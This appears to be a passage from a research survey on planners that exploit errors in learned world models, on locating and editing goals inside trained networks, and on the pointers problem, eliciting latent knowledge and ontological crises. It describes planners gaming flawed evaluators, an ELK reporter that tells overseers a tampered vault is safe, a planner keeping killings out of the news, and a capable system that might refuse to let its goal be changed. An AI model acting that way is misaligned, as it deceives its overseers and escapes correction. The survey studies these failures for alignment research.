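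The early runs give better evidence of exploitation, because the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing during some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller received the predictor's internal state as input, which gave it more ways to influence the predictions. Adding randomness to the simulated game made these tricks less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn from.

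### Planners that search too long

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether ordinary planners do the same. They ran the usual search with DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, a task much like TwoRoom, and executed the current plan after every round. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling from start to finish. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

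The formula v / (v + e) may explain the timing. As the search narrows, the candidates become more alike in true quality, so v shrinks while the errors remain. Tian and colleagues measured this share directly and found that 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

Wall is an extreme case, and much of the problem came from faulty data. In the recordings, the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, which DINO-WM also receives. The planner exploited the resulting error with oversized actions. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 82%. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

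Planners that follow the slope of the predicted cost seem especially prone to this. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tracked the difference between the true and predicted latent cost on PointMaze, a navigation task. The difference grew during the search with a gradient-based planner, but there was almost no difference with the cross-entropy method. The gradient-based planner succeeded 68% of the time and the cross-entropy method 92%. This is consistent with the results on Wall, because Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems on PointMaze.

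Another cause of many planning failures is how the planner samples actions. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed only this sampling. The usual planner draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so they partly cancel out. Repeating one action for the whole block let the search explore larger movements, and failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without changing the model. These include cases where the search missed a good plan and cases where the model overrated a bad one, so the percentage doesn't measure how common exploitation is.

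### Remedies and their costs

The table compares several remedies on the Wall task, all with the same planner and without replanning.

| Remedy | Success | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | |
| Limiting actions to the recorded range | 52% | The range of recorded actions |
| Stopping the search early | 56% | Trial problems to choose when to stop |
| Ensemble | 61% | Four more predictors |
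| Round-trip check | 76% | A small extra network |

Limiting the actions slightly lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, the plans that exploited the model mostly combined ordinary actions in a sequence that it mispredicted, so limiting individual actions could not exclude them.

A planner can instead penalise predicted latents that lie far from the recorded ones. The neighbour-graph cost function of You and colleagues does this as a side effect, because a latent far from the graph has a long first link to it. But this penalty explains at most a small part of the cost function's success in TwoRoom, since most of the improvement disappeared without the routes through the graph.

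Such penalties miss plans whose predicted endpoint looks normal. On Wall, all but one of the exploited plans had predicted endpoints as close to the training data as a real frame would be. The model had predicted a realistic scene that the actions would not produce. Distance from the training data was no better than chance at distinguishing exploited plans from successful ones.

The round-trip check therefore tests whether the actions match the prediction. A small network learns from recordings to estimate the total of the five actions between two latents. During planning, it makes this estimate for each pair of consecutive predicted latents, and the planner penalises any difference from the planned total. This adds at most about 3% to planning time, but the penalty can also exclude good plans. With the check, one model's success on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%, although the planner had rarely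 lost solved problems there without it.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The planner penalises plans on which their predictions disagree, on the assumption that their errors will differ. But models trained on the same faulty positions can all make the same error, which may be why the ensemble did worse on Wall than the check did. Ensembles also need more compute, because each model has to evaluate every candidate plan.

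Another approach is to train the world model on the results of the planner's plans. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), a network learned to improve plans by lowering a learned cost through a frozen world model. On the Cube task, the network exploited false predictions that the gripper would carry the cube away after missing it. Sommer and Schilling ran the plans in the simulator, fine-tuned the world model on the results and retrained the planner. Success rose from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with PLDM. Each round needed 3,600 new episodes, which would be slow and perhaps unsafe to collect on a real robot.

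Agrawal and colleagues had less success with this approach. Training on the states their gradient-based planner visited made no difference on Push-T or Wall. They had more success with adversarial training, which slightly alters recorded latents and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the predictor to give the correct next latent anyway. This raised PointMaze success from 68% to 98% without new recordings, but planning gets worse if the alterations are too large.

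A bounded target limits how hard the planner optimises. The planner can accept any plan whose predicted endpoint is close enough to the goal, or choose at random from the best fraction q of ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor called the second kind of planner a quantilizer. If a fraction p of ordinary plans would cause some harm, harmful plans can make up at most p/q of that best fraction, however badly the model ranks them. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the chance of harm is at most 1%, whereas a planner that always takes the top plan might choose a harmful one every time.

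The same limit applies to good plans. Random actions solve Push-T about 2% of the time. At that rate, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most 20% of the time, even if its scores are perfect. A smaller q allows more success but weakens the protection. A quantilizer works best when the plans it samples from are already good, for instance because they come from a policy trained on demonstrations.

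### Does an agent have to search against its own evaluator?

These remedies are still meant for a system that searches for the plan with the best score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of 2022 essays that an agent need not work this way. A goal can shape which plans an agent thinks of, as well as how it judges them. For example, a person who wants a clean kitchen usually starts washing the dishes, without searching all possible scenes for the one that would look cleanest to them. If they know that their judgement can be fooled, wanting a clean kitchen also gives them a reason to avoid plans that would fool it.

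The network Nguyen and colleagues trained to act directly from two latents is a simple example of a system that doesn't search. It learned from recorded actions, so its training never rewarded it for lowering a predicted cost, and it reached every TwoRoom goal.

Removing the search when acting is not enough to prevent exploitation if training selects strongly on the same flawed score. The Doom controller compared no plans while playing, but evolution had already selected it for a high score in the model. Sommer and Schilling's planner needs only 9 predicted rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the usual search, yet it exploited missed grasps because its training had optimised against the frozen model.

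An agent also needs a way to detect plans that exploit errors in its model. Tian and colleagues found no score based on the model's predictions alone that reliably separated these plans from successful ones. The round-trip check helped because it compared the predictions with the planned actions.

Turner seems right that a goal does not by itself require a search for extreme scores, though it is less clear how capable an agent can become without such a search. Imitation avoids selecting on the evaluator's errors, but it gives the agent little guidance in situations that the recordings don't cover. Comparing more plans can help in those situations, but it also makes the agent more likely to choose a plan because of an error in the evaluator.

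## Finding and changing goals inside trained networks

When a network isn't given its goal as an input, researchers have to find the goal before they can change it. For example, the controller that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved for Doom learned to avoid fireballs without any input that specified survival as a goal.

Three tests, each harder to pass than the one before, help to judge a claim that a researcher has found a goal inside a network:

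1. Reading: someone can recover the goal from the activations, by eye or with a probe.
2. Influence: changing the activations that represent the goal changes what the network does.
3. Control: the change makes the network pursue the intended new goal and alters nothing else.

Suppose a network stores its target position twice and moves towards the average of the two copies, both of which equal 10. A probe can read the target from either copy. If a researcher changes the first copy to 20, the network moves towards 15, so the edit influences the destination but doesn't fully control it. If the network ignored the first copy, the same edit would do nothing, although a probe could still read that copy perfectly.

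### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals in a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and chooses each move from a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze.

During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned almost the same reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal nobody intended.

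Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. When the number of steps to the cheese was the same, the network was more likely to go to it if the straight-line distance was shorter.

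A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, which form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers each. In 11 of the channels, the positive values appeared at the cheese's position and moved when the cheese moved. A person can see the cheese's position on these grids, so it passes the reading test without a probe.

To test influence, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes when the cheese was in the same place show that the channels also carry some information besides its position. The 40% probably understates the channels' influence, since a new cheese position doesn't always call for a different first move.

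### Changing a single activation

Mini and colleagues then set just one activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5. In many mazes, the network went towards the matching place in the maze instead of the real cheese. In others it didn't, just as it sometimes doesn't go towards real cheese.

To measure how far this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. If the direct route to a square takes n steps, and the network chooses the right move at each step with probability p₁, p₂, and so on, the score for that square is

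score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. A score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move, and 0.695 means a 2.6% chance, so the scores should not be read as success rates. Results also varied widely between squares. The edits worked best close to the route to the top-right corner and became less effective further from it. They also worked less well in larger mazes.

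Putting real cheese on a square drew the network there more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. An edit that misses some of the copies will probably retarget the network only partly, as in the example with two copies.

They also computed two offsets from whole sets of activations. The cheese vector is the activations for a maze with cheese minus the activations for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, and a vector from one maze could work in another. The corner vector is the activations for a maze altered so that its top-right point is higher up, minus the activations for the original maze. Adding this vector drew the network further into the corner. Applying both changes produced both effects, which suggests that the network represents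 its two goals at least partly separately.

It is less clear what these edits change. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, and editing channel 55 likewise seems to change where the network registers cheese. The tendency to go towards cheese comes from the later layers, which the edits do not change. The experiment therefore moved the target of an existing goal but did not give the network a new kind of goal, such as finding an exit.

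### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It reasons in writing, chooses one move, and receives the updated grid.

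Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what each square contains, using activations from just before the model starts reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, a small nonlinear network identified 76% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps show walls poorly and often mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. Still, the best single guess was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even on the largest grids.

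The model's moves broadly fit these maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best ones according to the decoded map. Among moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, so some mistakes may come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a different goal. But about 87% of all moves were right on the true grid, so the true grid predicts the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map, presumably because the probe adds errors.

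A decoder also predicted plans from the activations before reasoning. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. After reasoning, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but the map and longer plans were harder to decode.

The influence test used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. The second run had the same grid, but with either the agent or the goal moved so that a different action was best. Three layers were patched, one at a time, at several places in the text. Patching did not change the chosen action in any of the 456 runs.

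Patching all the layers at once, either at the tokens (pieces of text) that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer, did change the action. These results reveal little about where the goal is. In a transformer, later tokens get information about the grid only through the activations at the grid's own tokens, so replacing those activations in every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Patching every layer at the last token replaces the activations from which the model computes its answer.

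The experiment included a check for side effects. In 144 runs where both grids called for the same action, patching never changed the action. So patching didn't simply damage the model, though the grids were only seven by seven.

This model also shows signs of competing goals. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. But when a grid had a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on text about games may have taught the model to associate keys with progress. If so, changing its representation of the goal square would not remove its attraction to keys.

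### A network that refines its plan

Some networks revise a plan repeatedly before they output it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies one of these, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which fills in Sudoku grids and draws routes through 30-by-30 mazes. The model has two latent states and updates one more often than the other. In the experiments, it ran for 16 rounds of refinement.

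Linear probes did well on both states. They could tell whether the current maze answer was a valid path from start to goal with 95.7% accuracy from the slow state and 92.1% from the fast one. To see whether the network uses what the probes read, Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe's direction ŵ from the latent state:

z ← z − (z·ŵ) ŵ

Removing the probe's direction from the latents made the probe's reading the same for every latent. The network's answers hardly changed, and removing random directions had a similarly small effect on them. One possible reason is that the network also stores the information in other directions, which the removal left intact.

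Replacing a whole state had much larger effects. From the fourth round onward, inserting the fast state from a different maze lowered the rate of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Inserting the slow state had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the rate by 26 points. The probes had not revealed this difference, because they worked about equally well on both states.

These replacements passed the influence test, but they broke the route rather than redirecting it to a new destination. The Sudoku result came closer to control. Inserting the slow state from another puzzle pushed the answer towards that puzzle's solution, but it also overwrote some of the original puzzle's fixed digits.

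Rodrigues and Kang then looked for a smaller set of important features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the rate of valid maze paths by 3.0 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the network trained with a more complete error signal, removing 50 features lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 30 points, whether they were the most active or chosen at random. The network depends on these features, but neither ranking them by activity nor probing showed where to make a precise edit.

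### Readable quantities and causal ones

A probe finds whatever correlates with a quantity, and the network may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged whether factual statements were true, under instructions to answer deceptively. An existing probe w reads truth from its activations h. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, so the probe's reading is approximately a sum over features:

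w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weights strongly changed it for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%.

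The first group had a built-in advantage because the researchers chose it partly for its effect on the answer. On statements they had not used for the ranking, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. A feature with a large probe weight contributes little to the probe's reading if it is rarely active, but the probe's information was still useful when the researchers combined it with how active each feature is. Sixteen features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features with the largest probe weights.

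Even the effective edits did not make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy did not improve. The features influence the answer, but removing them mainly pushes it towards "false", whether or not the statement is true.

The opposite mismatch occurs too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in simple pictures. They took an object that appeared in two pictures with different totals and swapped its activations between them. In the middle layers, the swap changed the network's count to that of the other picture, although a linear probe could barely read the total from those activations. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from an object's activations with over 90% accuracy,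 but swapping them had no effect.

Huang and Chang suggest that the network gathers partial information from the object tokens in the middle layers and has finished by the last layers. The total becomes readable at those tokens later, when the answer no longer depends on them. Their explanation is tentative because they tested one small model on 20 pairs of artificial pictures.

A search for goals that relies on linear probes can miss a quantity that controls what a network does. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and the network turns left if they are equal and right if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone predicts the turn, and a linear probe on both does no better than always guessing the average. Yet flipping the sign of either one reverses the turn every time.

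### What a linear probe shows

A probe can recover a quantity from a network that has learned nothing about it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a wide enough network with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth quantity. In their two-factor simulation, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 features.

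They propose three stricter tests. One reverses the probe and predicts the features f from the factors s:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − (Ws + b)‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

W and b are the best linear fit, so the reverse R² is the share of the features' variation that is linear in the factors. For the coil-spring latent, (0.1s, cos s, sin s), an ordinary probe recovers s perfectly, but the reverse R² is only about 0.26 if s is spread evenly from 0 to 20. LeWorldModel's position probe in TwoRoom is a similar case.

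A second test checks whether the factors account for the features' main directions of variation. In the third test, a researcher fits the probe under one set of conditions and tries it under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to DINOv3, a widely used image encoder, with cartoon scenes of people and animals. An ordinary probe recovered the positions of these figures with an R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was only 0.18, but this was higher than the 0.02 for an untrained copy of the encoder. On scenes in a different drawing style, the probe's correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Larger encoders in this family had better probe results but a lower reverse R².

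A network may still use a quantity with a low score, because a direction with little variation can have a large effect on later layers. None of the three tests involves an intervention. Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering along low-scoring directions to work in familiar situations but less well in new ones. That would matter for goals, since people usually want an edited goal to hold in situations they haven't tried.

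### How reliable steering vectors are

A steering vector v changes an activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. These models start out as language models, and some of their neurons still promote words such as "slow" or "up". Häon and colleagues held the activations of chosen groups of these neurons at a fixed value, which adds a combination of the neurons' output vectors to the layer's normal output.

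In simulation, the "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones. On a real robot arm, the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy along a lower path, and the "slow" neurons made the model output smaller movements. For the speed comparison, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the researchers recorded the movements the steered model output. Random neurons had little effect, and adding the word "slow" or "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

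These edits changed how the arm moved but not its task. They are evidence that a user can adjust how a robot moves without retraining it, but not that a vector can send the robot to a different destination. A vector that matched "up" in one model or task could also have a different effect in another.

In both the robot and the maze, steering often worked in one direction only:

| Quantity | Change that worked | Opposite change |
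|---|---|---|
| Maze: attraction to cheese | Subtracting the cheese vector reduced it | Adding the vector had no effect |
| Maze: attraction to the corner | Adding the corner vector increased it | Subtracting the vector did not reduce it |
| Robot: speed | "Slow" neurons reduced it | "Fast" neurons gave about the usual speed |
| Robot: height | "Low" neurons reduced it | "High" neurons gave about the usual height |

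Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent the robot's usual movement as fast and high. Adding the cheese vector might have failed for a similar reason, because the activations already represent the cheese. That doesn't explain why subtracting the corner vector failed. Whatever the cause, a vector that works with a positive α may not work with a negative one.

A goal also has to shape the steps that lead to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested this in Qwen-3 language models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already represented the next word. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which usually got the article right, features for the planned word were active before the article. Switching them off made the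 correct "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, making them five times as strong made "an" more likely.

When Hanna and Ameisen used these features for steering, the models often produced the planned word but seldom the "a" or "an" that should come before it. In ordinary prose, larger models did better at both, though they improved faster at producing the word than at preparing for it. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom arranged a line in advance to fit its rhyme. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may plan further ahead.

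### Retargeting the search

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using this kind of knowledge to align an AI system. If the system plans by searching, researchers could find the search and the place where it gets its target, then replace that target with one of the system's own learned concepts. They would still have to choose the concept, but they would not have to define it in a reward function.

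A user can already retarget LeWorldModel's search by replacing z_g. The proposal depends on whether training produces a similar arrangement in networks that nobody designed to have one. For the proposal to work, a network needs a search process, a separate place for the target, and a format in which people can read and write targets.

There is reason to expect all this in capable systems. To reach a distant goal, a system has to pursue many smaller ones, such as getting a key and then opening a door. Learning a separate search for each would be wasteful. A single search for all of them needs to take the current goal as an input, in a format that can express many different goals. GPT-OSS-20B's perfect record with keys and doors is consistent with such a search but doesn't show that the model uses one.

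Evidence of search inside these networks is limited. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model comes closest to searching, since it improves its answer over repeated rounds, but its maze routes were largely settled after the first round. The maze-solving network may not search at all. A search over routes would compare their lengths in steps, but this network also responded to how close the cheese looked. GPT-OSS-20B may do much of its searching in its written reasoning. Editing that text is the most direct way to change the target of the search, though it would not remove goals acquired in training.

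The cheese channels are the best candidate for a separate place that stores the goal. They hold a location that later layers use, and writing a new location there often redirects the network. But there are at least 11 of them, the network also tracks cheese in other ways, and its tendency to head for the corner doesn't depend on these channels. Arghal and colleagues patched three layers of GPT-OSS-20B, and none was enough to redirect a move.

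The format varies just as much. Channel 55 is close to ideal because a person can point to a square and change the matching number, but it can only express places. In GPT-OSS-20B, the map was readable mainly with a nonlinear probe, which doesn't supply a single direction to add. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the directions of features also keep drifting for a while after their meanings have formed. An explanation that holds for one saved version of a model may fail for a later one, so researchers would have to find the target again after further training.

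Some alignment researchers see no reason to expect a single goal slot. They think the first very capable systems will have many partly conflicting tendencies, and that what these systems end up pursuing will depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Replacing one target would leave the other tendencies in place, and those could later determine what the system pursues. A far more capable system might eventually settle on one coherent goal, but by then it might not let anyone change it.

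The first half of this objection fits the evidence from small networks well. The maze-solving network had two goals after training on a single reward, and the language model pursued useless keys. The second half concerns systems far beyond any tested in these experiments. The objection doesn't show that retargeting is impossible, since Mini and colleagues were able to weaken one goal while strengthening another. But researchers would need to find every important goal and check that their edits still work in new situations.

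Designers could avoid searching a network for its goal by supplying the goal latent as an input, as Nguyen and colleagues did. This makes the intended goal easy to find and replace, but training can still create other goals elsewhere in the network. For example, the maze-solving network learned to head for the corner as well as the cheese, even though its input always showed where the cheese was.

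## Human goals and the concepts a model has learned

People can easily agree on where the cheese is in a maze, because they can see it in the picture and check whether an edit has moved it. Most of what people want from a capable system, such as a patient's recovery or a stranger's happiness, is harder to see. A planner can pursue such a goal only if something in its world model corresponds to the goal and the planner's cost function depends on it. The identifiability theorems do not settle whether such a correspondence exists, because they assume a list of true factors that may not include happiness.

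### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by John Wentworth, reaches the difficulty in four steps.

1. People care about the actual state of the world, including parts they will never see. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is living happily wants this to be true, and may never find out whether it is.
2. They describe what they care about using the variables of their own world models, such as trees, cars and other people. Few people have wishes about molecules or about the light reaching their eyes.
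3. Nobody observes these variables directly. People infer them, and the evidence may not settle the matter, since a smile can also be a grimace.
4. Another model may have no matching variable. Sometimes the world has nothing that matches either, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

A person's world model contains hidden variables, which are inferred but not observed. To the person, they feel like pointers to real things. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or which variables in another model, they correspond to, and what "correspond" means here. If a person states a goal in terms of these variables, an AI system that adopts the person's world model inherits its mistakes. If the system uses a better model of its own, the variables may not exist there.

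Wentworth treats the person as an idealised decision-maker who picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

a* = arg max E[u(H) | data, a]

H stands for the hidden variables and u for how much the person values each state of them. The expectation uses the person's own model. The person wants u(H) to be high, but their choices depend only on the expectation, so the choices also reflect any errors in their beliefs.

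Some wishes have no effect on choices. Suppose u is the sum of one term for the person's family and another for strangers the person's actions can't affect. The strangers' term is then the same for every action, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the person cares about these strangers deeply or not at all.

### Ranking pictures of worlds

Suppose an AI system learns a person's goals by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds has a genocide in a remote country, and the person would much prefer a world without it. But a few pictures show very little of a world, so unless the system already treats the genocide as worth showing, the person will probably rank the two worlds about equally.

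When a person ranks possible worlds from pictures, some pictures may show mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, and the person will rank those worlds low. Worlds with unreported killings will rank as high as peaceful ones, so "avoid news of genocide" fits the rankings better than "avoid genocide". A planner that optimises the learned ranking can then do well by keeping killings out of the news.

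The person could rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures. They would then have to predict what each action leads to, which may take more knowledge and time than they have. Some actions may not fit into their ontology, the set of variables they use to describe the world. A premodern farmer, for example, had no concepts for judging genetic engineering.

A photograph used as a goal has the same weakness on a small scale. If a planner's goal is a picture of a smiling patient, any scene with nearly the same latent as the picture will satisfy it, whether or not the patient is well.

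### Does language already supply the pointer?

Solving the pointers problem requires finding the variable in the system's model that matches the one in the human's model, and making the system's behaviour depend on it. The match also has to survive further learning.

Fluency in a human language may seem to solve the problem of finding the variable. If a system uses the word "honesty" sensibly in thousands of contexts, something inside it presumably tracks what people mean by honesty, and a user can refer to that by saying the word. Everyday requests already work this way. A robot controlled by a language model can pass the butter without anyone defining butter. The planner that matched predicted videos to written instructions never moved the wrong cube.

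Wentworth replies that even if the variable exists, someone still has to connect the system's training or program to it. Suppose training has produced a system that maximises how often a person presses a button, and the person offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with harmful side effects, as long as the person is unlikely to notice them before pressing the button.

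Critics answer that this is a problem of motivation. An alien could learn from a long conversation exactly what people mean by happiness, with no error in its concept, and still not care about it. Wentworth considers motivation and concepts together because every method of instilling a goal has to specify that goal. Whether the designer uses commands, rewarded examples or edited neurons, the method has to single out the intended concept and leave no loophole.

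Part of this dispute is about what to call the problem. The critics seem right that language makes it much easier to find variables that represent ordinary things. But a system can predict very well how people will use a word without having the same concept of what the word refers to. The difference may appear only in unusual cases, where people are unsure or mistaken.

### Labels that favour a model of the judge

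People could try to find the right variable by labelling examples and fitting a probe to the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how this can fail even when the model's latents contain the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor receives images from the vault's camera and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. A planner searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. The video can look perfect even if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

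The obvious remedy is to train an additional output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal computation. People supply the answers for scenes they fully understand and hope the reporter will also be right about scenes they don't. At least two kinds of reporter can do well in this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor represents what is at every position (x, y, z), the translator looks up where the diamond is and outputs "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator ignores most of this information and computes what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the plan.

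If every label is correct, both reporters have zero error, so training on the labels favours neither. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people misjudge 100 of 10,000 training scenes. The direct translator's answers differ from those 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label. When a later plan would fool everyone into thinking the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

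Most probes in earlier experiments avoided this danger because their labels came from a physics simulation, which records the true position of every object. There is no equivalent record of whether people are happy.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible fix: rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's latent state. But a bad reporter can also earn this reward. It can work out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then pick one using the latent state as a source of random numbers, so that its answers vary with the latent state without reporting what that state represents. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the problem seems especially hard when the human and the predictor have very different ontologies.

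More cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible case of failure. This method shows that human labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often real networks learn the dishonest one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is sometimes the most natural solution, since the predictor already represents what is happening.

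### When the model changes its ontology

A match between a human variable and a model's variable can also stop holding after it is found. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a system with a model based on classical physics, whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If a model based on quantum physics replaces the old one, it may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal would then no longer have a clear meaning.

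De Blanc's proposal is to translate the states of the new model into states of the old one. If U₀ gives the utility of each old state, and φ turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states, the new utility is the average of U₀ under that distribution:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s → s′) U₀(s′), summed over the old states s′

A program finds φ by searching for it together with a second map, from the old model back to the new one. Translating a state from either model into the other, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the first model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

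In a small test, a system believes that it is in a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |

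The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is surely what the designer wanted. But if the goal had been to stand at old location 2, the same map would give new location 2 a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal determines whether the new middle location should count, and the 0.5 comes only from the symmetry of the corridor.

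De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the ontology. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy for the world, and the system might manipulate them. A designer could also keep the old ontology and fit all new observations into it, but the predictions may get worse.

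Retraining a system like LeWorldModel can rotate or reshape its latent space, so that a stored goal latent no longer represents the same scene. If the goal came from a photograph, the user can encode the photograph again, but a direction that a researcher found by inspecting the old network has no original input to re-encode.

People go through ontological crises too. Someone who has always justified honesty and family duty as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy might learn that there are no ghosts. They might then honour their ancestors' memory instead, decide that honesty matters for its own sake, or give up the duties. They can't work out which to choose from a better model of the world alone. But such a crisis may affect only a few of a person's values. Most people's reasons for protecting their children, for example, have nothing to do with ghosts.

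### Natural latents

Wentworth expects many concepts to match across minds because some patterns are useful to any learner. Trees, for example, recur all over the Earth, and examining one helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this. More generally, the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that which summaries are efficient depends largely on the world, so different learners in the same environment should arrive at similar ones.

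Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner can be certain of this. Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a hidden variable that explains everything the two have in common. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

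redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

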